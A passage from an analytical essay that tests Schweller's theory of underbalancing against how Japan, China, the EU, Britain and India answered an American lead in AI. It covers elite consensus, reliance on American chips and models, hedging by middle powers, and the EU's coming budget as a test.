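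| Japan | High, about China | Medium | High | High |
| China | High | Apparently high | Hard to observe | Low |
| EU | Low | Low | Mixed | Differs by country |
| Britain | Low | Fairly high | Mixed | Low |
| India | Medium | Medium | Low | Fairly low |

Schweller's theory would predict more from Britain than from the EU, and less from Japan under a minority government. Of its factors, only elite consensus matches the spending well, as it did in Poland and Germany after 2022. But Japan's leaders were worried about China and about losing their supply of chips. They were not trying to catch up with the United States, and they worked with American companies, so their programme is weak evidence of how states respond to an American lead.

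Five cases can't establish much. The two states with high consensus are also the two biggest spenders, but this would happen one time in ten even if consensus had no connection with spending. With four such variables to try, at least one would match this well by chance about a third of the time. Most of the money was committed before Mythos existed, and whoever rates the governments already knows what they spent.

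Reliance on American suppliers explains some of the pattern better. Britain, the EU and India could buy American chips and rent American models, so building their own was less urgent than it was for China, which could not count on either. China had both a united leadership and the most to fear from American policy, so its large response does not show that coherence helps.

Indian payment companies wanted access to the best American model whether or not India had its own. The United States was trying to keep its lead, but it also had companies that gained from a weaker policy. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, and its chief executive joined Trump's delegation to Beijing in May. Washington has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips there under licence.

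Some governments may have held back on purpose. Tran argues that countries with some technological strength, such as India, South Korea and Singapore, delay commitments because they cannot tell whose technology and rules will prevail, and choosing too early could tie them to the wrong supplier. Waiting is reasonable as long as the United States and China both want these countries' business, but it is less safe if a supplier can withdraw a model from every foreign customer at once, as happened in June.

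The allies' best defence is that an American lead may threaten them no more than American primacy did after 1991. If so, the small European programmes were not underbalancing in Schweller's strict sense, though they may still have been imprudent. IO+ expected the June order to do limited immediate economic damage, but warned that a foreign government could end such a service "at the stroke of a pen".

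The EU's next seven-year budget, which starts in 2028, will be a better test of European governments, because they are negotiating it after the June order and all 27 must agree. If their fear of depending on America now outweighs their divisions, they should keep the money for European chips and computing power, whereas Schweller would expect them to cut it.
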